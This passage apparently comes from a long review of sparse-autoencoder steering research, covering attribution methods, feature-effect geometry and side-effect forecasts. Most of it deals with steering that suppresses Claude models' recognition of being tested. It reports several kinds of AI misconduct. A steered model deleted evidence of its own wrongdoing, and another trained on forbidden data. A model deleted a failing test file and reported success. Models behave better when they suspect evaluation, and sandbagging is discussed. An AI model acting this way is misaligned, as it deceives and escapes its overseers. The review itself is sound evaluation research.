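Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, another way of scoring features, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs. A feature's score is the change in the output when its actual value replaces a typical one, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be filled in.

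They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using SAE features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They scored features with SHAP, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from typical values to the actual ones. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

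For the neural network, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly about which features mattered, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But they correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effect, and none reliably predicted its direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

The test is less informative about gradients in general, because the scores explain the classifier's output while the interventions change GPT-2's output. A classifier may rely on a feature that GPT-2's later layers ignore. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, took the gradient of the same output they measured. Excessive steering probably doesn't explain the poor match, because Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature by about half its typical activation.

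The averaging may explain why the scores failed to predict the direction of steering. For the logistic regression, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation on the test sentences and on 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, which makes the sign of the score mostly noise too. The classifier's raw weights, which don't depend on this difference, predicted the direction of steering with a correlation of 0.41.

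SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of ablation effects only weakly, but better than averaged scores did. Among active features, the sentence-level scores had an average correlation of 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network, while the averaged scores had negative correlations. Averaged scores predicted the size of the effect better for the neural network, but the difference was not significant for the logistic regression.

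Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP scores distinguished the features that changed from randomly chosen others with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, although GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature the deletion switched off has little activation left to score.

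These results come from one SAE and one task, and the correlations were unstable in small samples. In ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The response in later layers

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) measured how later layers respond as steering strength varies. Each steering vector combines several SAE features and is meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask a particular kind of question, such as one about implementation. Morise fed the model prepared text, added a vector at layer 16 for a single token, and recorded which features fired at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31.

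The response measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often each feature fired after the edit and how often it fired on the target questions. It is zero when the frequencies match and rises as they differ more. At every layer, the divergence changed smoothly with the edit's strength and roughly followed a parabola. The strength that minimised the divergence was similar across layers.

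The derivative at zero strength shows whether steering initially moves the features towards the target, but not the strength at which they start to move away again. This reversal can happen even when the features respond linearly to steering. For example, if an activation equals the steering strength α and the target is 3, the squared distance to the target is (3 − α)², a parabola that falls until α = 3 and then rises.

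The smooth curves suggest that the edit passes through the later layers in an orderly way. But they average over 200 texts and four positions in each, which could hide jumps on individual prompts, and they don't show the effect of any single feature.

The edit had little effect on the next token's activations, even when the model continued from the token it had generated under steering instead of the prepared one. Morise concludes that researchers must apply the vector repeatedly to sustain the effect. As they do, the model's context also includes more and more text generated under steering, which a derivative taken on the original prompt doesn't cover.

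When steering was applied repeatedly during generation, the share of questions of the intended kind rose with strength, but fluency and correct formatting eventually declined. Morise designed the vectors with a second-order formula, which includes curvature and can limit how far an edit moves the model from ordinary text. A first-order version uses only the slope. It scored best overall among the methods compared in a test of weak steering towards safer responses, but it can't account for the growing side effects of strong steering.

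### Checking a prediction

A very small edit tests whether the derivative is right. In the example, an edit of 0.1 gives a change of 0.195, or 1.95 per unit of strength, and this ratio approaches 2 as the edit shrinks. If the ratio approaches another number, the gradient may leave out part of the computation, such as a change in attention, or the two calculations may edit different tokens or scale the decoder vector differently. Rounding error can hide the effect of a very small edit, and Guo and colleagues used double precision for this check on Llama-3.1-8B.

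Halving a small edit should cut the prediction's error to about a quarter. Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern in all four models when they scaled down edits that ablated several features at once.

A strength sweep shows where the prediction fails. Measuring F only at strengths 1 and 3 would give 1.5 both times, which might suggest that strength makes no difference, and measuring it only at 4 would show no effect. The sweep should cover the feature's natural range and the strength used to support the claim, with enough points between them to show whether the trend reverses.

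Steering in both directions helps reveal nonlinearity only if the researcher reports the two effects separately. At strengths of 3 and −3, F changes by 1.5 and −10.5. If the response were linear, the two changes would add to zero, but they add to −9. Their difference hides this nonlinearity, as in the two-sided measurements above. A large negative edit may also push an SAE feature's activation below zero, a value the encoder never produces, so an asymmetry may partly reflect an unnatural edit.

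One can also average the gradient along the path from the original activation to the edited one. The slope of F falls from 2 at the start to −1 at a strength of 3, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.5, the true change. With enough points, this method recovers the full effect of the edit whenever the response is smooth. It also shows where the slope changes sign, and it can divide the effect of a joint edit among the features involved.

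You still have to repeat a TopK selection at the end of the path, because gradients miss the jumps. Li tested this on ablations that removed all 16 selected features at once from the Pythia-70M pair. Using one derivative and then selecting again gave a median error of 0.670, slightly worse than the 0.631 from keeping the original selection. Using five derivatives along the path and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124 or less.

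## Does one feature have the same effect in every context?

Steering a feature adds the same decoder vector on every prompt, but the effect can vary because the local Jacobian varies. In the earlier toy function, f(h) = (h₁²/2, h₁ − h₂), steering with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) at h = (2, 1) initially changes the later activation by (1.2, −0.2) per unit of strength. At h = (−2, 3), where the toy feature is also active, the change is (−1.2, −0.2). The Jacobian is correct at both points, but a researcher who tested only one would predict the wrong sign for the first component at the other. Claims about model states usually cover many prompts, so they need effects that hold across those prompts.

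### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang and colleagues measured this variation with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They ablated one feature at a time after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, on up to 64 prompts where it was active, and compared each result with an unedited reconstruction. Each prompt gave a vector of changes, with one number per vocabulary token. They scaled these vectors to length 1 to remove differences in strength, then compared their directions.

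The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and four ablations change the logits by (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. If the last two changes were (0, 1) instead, the average would be 1/3. Both sets have a simple structure that a low average hides. FEGA therefore tests for several shapes in a fixed order and assigns the first one that fits:

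| Shape | Pattern of effects | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | All point roughly the same way | Average pairwise cosine of at least 0.80 |
| Axis | All lie near one line, but some point each way | At least 15% of prompts on each side |
| Mixture | Two to four clusters, each with its own direction | Average cosine of at least 0.70 within each cluster |
| Subspace | All lie in a space of 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions | At least 90% of the squared length in that space |
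| Residual | An average direction plus variation in 2 to 4 dimensions | At least 80% of the variation in those dimensions |

A feature that passes none of these tests can still get the label of the nearest partly supported shape. FEGA labels its effects diffuse if they spread over many directions, and calls their shape undefined if the evidence fits none of the available descriptions, including diffuse. FEGA assigns no shape to features with fewer than eight measurable effects.

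### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues distinguish features by what stays constant when they are active. What they call value-like features carry much the same information each time, as a feature for Paris does in questions about capitals and about tourism. What they call pointer-like features support the same operation each time but on different content, as when a feature helps the model copy different words. The name comes from programming, where a pointer is a variable that stores the location of a value.

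To find pointer-like features, the researchers used three tasks with arbitrary answers. In one, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. In another, the model finds a pair of trigger words in a list and gives the label that the prompt assigned to the pair. The third, PrOntoQA, uses invented rules such as "every storpist is a stopin". A translation task depends on both the prompt, which sets the languages, and the model's knowledge of the words. For each task, the researchers kept features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the prompt families.

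The fifth task, RAVEL, supplied the value-like features. A search looks for a small set of features that makes the model place Paris in Japan when their values are replaced with those from a prompt about Tokyo, without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. The search was not very selective with the ReLU SAE. It chose 12,900 of about 65,000 features, many of which may have little to do with countries.

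They repeated the analysis with ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains increasingly large nested sets of features, so the smallest set must reconstruct the activation reasonably well by itself. The shares below cover only features with enough measurable effects, which excludes 45% of the RAVEL features. The last column combines the other four tasks and all three SAEs, and a feature chosen for two tasks counts twice.

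| Shape | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka | Operations and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |
| Ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Subspace, residual or nearly one-dimensional | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

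Rays are rare in every group. Fact features differ from the others mainly in how often their effects stay within a few dimensions. They are no more likely to have a single consistent direction, but the last column contains only three rays, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

The pointer-like features can be important even though their effects are scattered. Ablating the nine TopK features for the labelling task together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps copy "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another should affect different logits on each, so one would expect scattered effects from a feature that does this well.

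FEGA also compares changes across the entire vocabulary, whereas a claim about a state often concerns one output. Suppose four ablations change three logits by (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3). The average pairwise cosine is −0.2, although the first logit rises by exactly 1 every time. A feature could therefore raise the logit of a refusal token consistently while its other effects vary widely. The rarity of rays is a reason to check a feature's effect on the relevant logit across many prompts, but it doesn't show that features with a consistent effect on one logit are rare.

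The results come from one small model and one layer. An edit near the middle of the network passes through many layers before it reaches the logits, so effects may be more consistent for SAEs nearer the output.

### Can side effects be forecast?

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict how consistently a feature would steer, using statistics that need no intervention. The experiment used 300 features in each of four models and 2,048 48-token Wikipedia passages. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at the last token with a strength of 1. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan made this edit at layer 12 and used an SAE at layer 16 to measure which other features changed.

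Duan measures consistency in two ways. Signed stability is the average cosine between each context's logit change and the mean change over all contexts. Absolute stability ignores the sign of each cosine, so a feature whose effect reverses can still score highly. Duan uses absolute stability as the main measure of consistency when testing whether the forecasts help choose features. Duan measures side effects by counting the later features whose activations change by more than 0.05.

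The forecasts used the lengths and overlaps of encoder and decoder vectors, how often features fire together, and the direct effect of each decoder vector on the logits. A linear model fitted to some features predicted the results for others. The table gives the strongest single statistic in each model and the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Signed stability | Later features moved | Strongest single statistic |
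|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Overlap with other decoder vectors (0.466 with features moved) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | Size of direct logit effect (0.391 with features moved) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | Length of encoder vector (0.350 with signed stability) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | Size of direct logit effect (0.464 with features moved) |

These forecasts beat ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. But the best statistic differs between models, so a rule learned from one may not work on another. The results were weakest in Gemma, where the correlation for absolute stability was only 0.028, and the one for signed stability fell to 0.237 after Duan controlled for effect size, edit strength and the feature's natural activation. The same controls barely changed the correlation in GPT-2 small.

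Duan then used the forecasts to choose features and steered them on new text. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to steer cleanly had an average absolute stability of 0.610, compared with 0.538 for those predicted to steer badly, and steering them changed fewer other features per unit of effect. In Gemma, the features predicted to steer cleanly were less stable (0.174 compared with 0.214), though this difference could be due to chance, and steering them changed about 4% fewer later features per unit of effect. In Llama, using the forecasts reduced this side effect by about a quarter but did not clearly improve stability.

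Duan's stability scores can be compared roughly with FEGA's threshold for a ray. If every pair of effects has a cosine of c and there are many contexts, each effect has a cosine of about √c with the average effect, so FEGA's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a signed stability of about 0.89. In GPT-2 small, signed stability equalled absolute stability, so even the best group fell well short of 0.89. In Gemma, signed stability was below 0.1 for every group of features in the main screening test. The two experiments use different edits and texts, but both suggest that few features in Gemma's middle layers have effects in a consistent direction.

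Much of the low stability in Gemma probably comes from differences between the prompts' Jacobians rather than from excessive steering. An edit of strength 1 is small compared with the residual vector, so the Jacobian should predict its effect fairly well on each prompt. Rounding error could also make such small effects vary.

### Input features and output features

A cheaper approach is to steer once on a neutral prompt and see whether the model responds as expected. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which introduced the input and output scores described earlier, does this with the prompt "In my experience,". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* takes the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most promotes and finds the one that ranks highest after strong steering. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is

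(1 − r/V)p after steering, minus the same quantity before steering

The factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is close to the rise in that token's probability. The input score is computed without steering, as the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 promoted tokens.

Features with high input scores are called input features, and those with high output scores are called output features. Few features are both. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores are high in the first half of the layers and output scores are high in the last third. Features in between tend to score low on both. FEGA and Duan studied layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, so they probably sampled few output features.

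An input feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Steering it moderately had no visible effect, but steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An output feature at layer 22 promotes words for hair, and steering it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Selecting features by output score improved steering on 50 other prompt openings. Continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's promoted tokens without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only features that scored at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no clear improvement. A single neutral prompt therefore gives some information about a feature's effect in other contexts, but this test is partly circular because the score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

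The test on the *AxBench* benchmark avoids this problem, since a language model judges whether the text contains the intended concept. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores that *AxBench* had reported for Gemma-2-9B. Part of this came from rerunning the benchmark, because the SAE scores were already higher before any selection:

| Layer | Reported by *AxBench* | Rerun, all features | Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 |
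|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Selection raised the score to 1.9 times the rerun's score at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31, a smaller gain than the headline figure. Selection also drops the concepts whose features score badly, while the benchmark's scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover every concept. The gain doesn't help someone who needs to steer one of the dropped concepts.

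### Effects outside the labelled topic

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already found that a feature's effects could extend beyond the topic in its label. The team steered 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, using factors from −20 to 20, and checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for every feature and dropped sharply beyond that range.

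Even within this range, some features changed answers on other topics. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire in text about age bias. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigration. The team thought links between the concepts might explain this.

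Broad effects were sometimes useful. A feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of another test without lowering accuracy. The results are fairly noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question. They steered the model during the question as well as the answer, so some of the change may come from how it processed the question.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, a group outside Anthropic, repeated parts of this work on Llama 3.1. They found a feature at layer 18 that fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering it with a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a passage that would otherwise have mentioned it.

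They found a similar usable range of strengths and got the best results in the middle layers. Steering early layers often produced chaotic text, while steering late layers usually had little effect. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found in later layers. One possible reason is that the output-score experiments scaled their edits by an activation measured on the prompt, so the edits could grow with the activations.

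Ronge and colleagues also object to using MMLU to define a usable range, because a feature that does nothing would pass the test. This criticism of the range is fair, but Anthropic's bias and politics results show that several features did change the model's answers within that range.

Some effects were surprising because the feature was badly labelled. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on photographic exposure, and negative steering suppressed the word "exposure" in both settings. Another, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", and steering it with a coefficient of −20 made the model write "casket" instead in a sentence about a funeral. In both cases, the feature seems to have had a consistent effect on a word or part of a word, but its label described a topic. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often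 labels are wrong in this way.

### Does a clearer label mean a more dependable effect?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability and steering scores across 90 SAEs. They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use descriptions of features to predict when they fire. The steering score comes from *AxBench* and is averaged over 100 features for each SAE.

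They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The coefficient was 0.298, so the SAE with clearer labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The coefficient was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, though that could be due to chance.

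Wang and colleagues then selected features by amplifying each one once and measuring the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They kept the features that caused a large change in either direction. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over selection by output score. Among the selected features, the relationship between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

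A clearer label is therefore at best a weak sign of better steering, and it may not predict steering at all among features already chosen for their strong effect on the output. But the comparison is between whole SAEs, so label clarity and steering could be more closely related among the features within one SAE. The steering score is also an average over instructions, so a feature that works moderately well on every instruction can get the same score as one that works very well on half of them and fails on the rest.

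## What has steering shown about whether a model recognises a test?

Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it will look safer than it is. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". It is verbalised when the model writes that a scenario looks like a test, and unverbalised when its activations suggest recognition but its text doesn't mention it. Reading transcripts can reveal only the verbalised kind.

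*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which Claude 3 Opus, while searching a text for information, remarked that an out-of-place statement was probably a test. By late 2025, such remarks were affecting how much weight developers put on their own results. Apollo Research, an outside group, found little deception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said it did not publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

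One response to test recognition is to make tests more realistic. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Another response is to use steering to weaken the model's representation of a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic has done this for several models by inhibiting directions associated with tests, that is, steering along them with a negative strength.

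### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Four SAE features were more active in the final model on tests for misaligned behaviour. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

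The team found six more features less systematically, for example by looking at which ones were active when the model said it was in a test. They also made four contrastive vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with one simply having a conversation with a user.

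They inhibited one direction at a time, at every token position. The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, company emails show that the model has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

| Test | Awareness verbalised, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, direction inhibited |
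|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions reduced verbalised awareness. Most directions either left misaligned actions at zero or raised them to between 1 and 5%. As a control, the team steered with ten random SAE features scaled to the same length as the chosen features. These reduced verbalised awareness by less and produced no misaligned actions. The largest result among the 14 directions was eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 scenarios. That is unlikely to be chance when the controls produced none, although it is the highest of 14 results. The evidence from the research sabotage test is much weaker because "a few percent" of 50 prompts is only one or a few cases.

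In the scenario about shared techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers inhibited the contrastive vector for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unverbalised awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that unsteered models usually write before a misaligned action, so the edit may have made it carry out whatever actions were available, or reason less well.

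The team also steered the model during automated behavioural audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and plays the other parts over many turns. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one audit, the steered model trained a classifier on data marked "DO NOT USE", and wrote that doing so violated the stated policy. The increases came mostly from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

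The 8–9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It was the highest rate for any direction, and the edits left some awareness in place and may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour.

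An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was easier to steer into misbehaviour. Inhibiting some directions made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4. If steering removed a similar share of awareness from both snapshots, the difference suggests that later training improved behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

To see whether the features also matter when the model isn't edited, the team sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot for each honeypot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four features that had grown during training predicted only weakly whether the model would misbehave. Activations from the prompt alone, which can't be a reaction to the response, were even weaker predictors. The features therefore seem to account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

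Tim Hua, who was working on similar experiments in the MATS research programme, welcomed the study, especially the evidence that the features had become more active during training and the description of how steering changed the model's behaviour. He also thought there were obvious ways to steer more strongly, such as steering at several layers at once, or averaging the vectors that gave the best combinations of low verbalised awareness and high misalignment and steering with the average. Both had worked well in his group's experiments. If he is right, Anthropic may have underestimated the effect of awareness, although stronger edits are more likely to damage the model's reasoning.

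### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the method on Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5. Steering again reduced verbalised awareness of being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots, which may partly explain the small effect on behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a more uniform procedure, which used four contrastive vectors and no SAE features. The researchers took the vectors from every layer and scaled them so that a strength of 1 matched the average activation length in the middle layer. They steered at 0.1, roughly the highest strength at which garbled output remained negligible. The controls were vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". They resemble the test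 vectors more closely than random SAE features do, because the researchers made both the same way.

In the audits, inhibiting only one of the four vectors, the one from the pair that contrasts testing with conversation, clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. The increase was greatest for cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and smaller for seeking power or self-preservation and for deceiving users unprompted. With this vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but still better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

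The other tests showed little change. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, even where steering greatly reduced verbalised awareness. To check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability), the researchers inhibited awareness and refusal vectors while the model answered biology questions, and found no significant change in accuracy.

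A near-zero rate is reassuring only if steering removed the awareness. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated verbalised awareness, but unverbalised awareness remained fairly common by this measure.

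This rule may exaggerate the absolute rate. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 1% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of responses from a model with no test awareness. The drop under steering is better evidence than the remaining rate. Still, the check shows that a model can stop mentioning tests and still show some signs of recognising them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

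The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, estimates how often unverbalised awareness occurs. Anthropic first removed audit transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into short descriptions, at the start of each of the model's turns. A language model judged whether each description suggested awareness of a test.

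Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed some form of awareness. In most of that 7.6%, the awareness was unverbalised. Awareness has more chances to appear over a whole conversation. Of the conversation branches, meaning conversations presented to the model as separate, 71.3% showed no unverbalised awareness.

For comparison, the team examined about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Only seven, or roughly 0.3%, showed unverbalised awareness, and none mentioned a test. The method might detect awareness more often in real situations with higher stakes, which look more like the audits.

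As a second measure, the researchers built a probe from the average difference between activations on prompts that called a situation a test and on prompts that described it without calling it a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation descriptions, but both methods clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. In one, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. It wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the activation descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation.

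The steering experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview and three contrastive vectors. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. The steering strength and type of control were the same as for Opus 4.6.

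Inhibiting any of the three vectors reduced the model's verbalised awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though the model still behaved better than unsteered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with misuse rose most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but only because of small changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Inhibition had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation.

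SAE features can miss test awareness that other tools suggest. During training, Mythos Preview broke a test that had been passing, deleted the test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbaliser produced descriptions of a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. It did not check whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

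### Does the model behave well because it thinks it is being tested?

The simplest explanation is that the model behaves better when it believes someone is evaluating it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that the Sonnet 4.5 results are what one would expect if an awareness feature affected behaviour, because inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" reduced remarks about tests and increased misaligned actions. The controls support this for the SAE features, and the deleted files suggest that the effect can occur without the model mentioning a test.

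This explanation doesn't require a plan to deceive the evaluators. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Hua also liked the discussion of harmless reasons for test awareness to grow in training, one being that thinking about what an evaluator wants helps a model provide it. Whether the model plans to deceive matters for predicting what it will do later, but the steering results are the same either way.

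Two results fit the explanation poorly. In the financial crimes test, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. In the Mythos Preview audits, alignment scores were not obviously different in the scenarios that evoked the most unverbalised awareness. Neither is decisive, because the models may have recognised more tests than the researchers detected, and scenarios differ in other ways.

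Anthropic suggests another explanation for the Opus 4.6 results: the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test. A person seeking dangerous help may invent an identity or call the request fiction, so a representation of fake or contrived content would also be useful in deployment. Inhibiting that representation would then make the model easier to deceive. If so, the model's safe behaviour would not depend on being watched, and it would still have this protection in ordinary use.

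The misuse explanation better fits the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Steering mainly increased cooperation with misuse, while blackmail and sabotage by Opus 4.6 stayed near zero. However, blackmail would also stay near zero if the model still recognised that scenario as a test, as the activation oracle suggests it did. For Sonnet 4.5, the misuse explanation fits the passive compliance in the audits but not the deletion of files, which the model did to cover up its own misconduct.

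The J-lens results are ambiguous in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used it to remove representations such as "fake" and "fictional", but "fictional" could apply to a safety test, a novel or a user's cover story. Measuring the same representations on real attempts at misuse could separate the two explanations. If they are as active there as in tests, they probably help the model recognise misuse. The Claude Code transcripts can't settle this because ordinary coding work should contain few such attempts.

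The edit might also damage the model's behaviour more generally. The controls make this less likely, since random features caused no misaligned actions in the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots and the sentences about trains had small effects in the later models. The unchanged biology scores in Opus 4.6 are also evidence against a broad loss of ability, although multiple-choice questions may not detect damage to judgement over a long task.

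In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the random features matched the chosen SAE features in length, but Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the contrastive vectors, so we don't know how their effects compare with those of a random edit of the same size. The file deletions occurred during steering with one of these vectors. A vector could also combine awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, so that inhibiting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

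Outside Anthropic, the UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a blackmail scenario. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, reports that control vectors unrelated to safety changed the model's behaviour as much as the awareness vectors did. If this second-hand account is accurate, the GLM-5 result can't be attributed to evaluation awareness, and controls that have a small effect in one model may not have a small effect in another.

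The controls give fairly good evidence that the effects in Claude models depend on which direction researchers inhibit. They don't show whether that direction represents being watched or something broader, such as suspicion that a situation isn't genuine. The broader reading seems more likely for the later models, because much of the change concerns misuse.

### Tests where the hidden behaviour is known

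Researchers don't know how a deployed model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, so they can't check whether steering reveals the right behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model to behave differently during evaluation and deployment. They then steered it to show its deployment behaviour on prompts that looked like tests. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not have picked up the trained behaviour directly. This shows that the method can work, but a difference that researchers train into a model may be easier to reverse than one that arises on its own.

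A small experiment from 2025 had a less convincing result. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered with 15 features from an SAE at layer 50, each at four strengths, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

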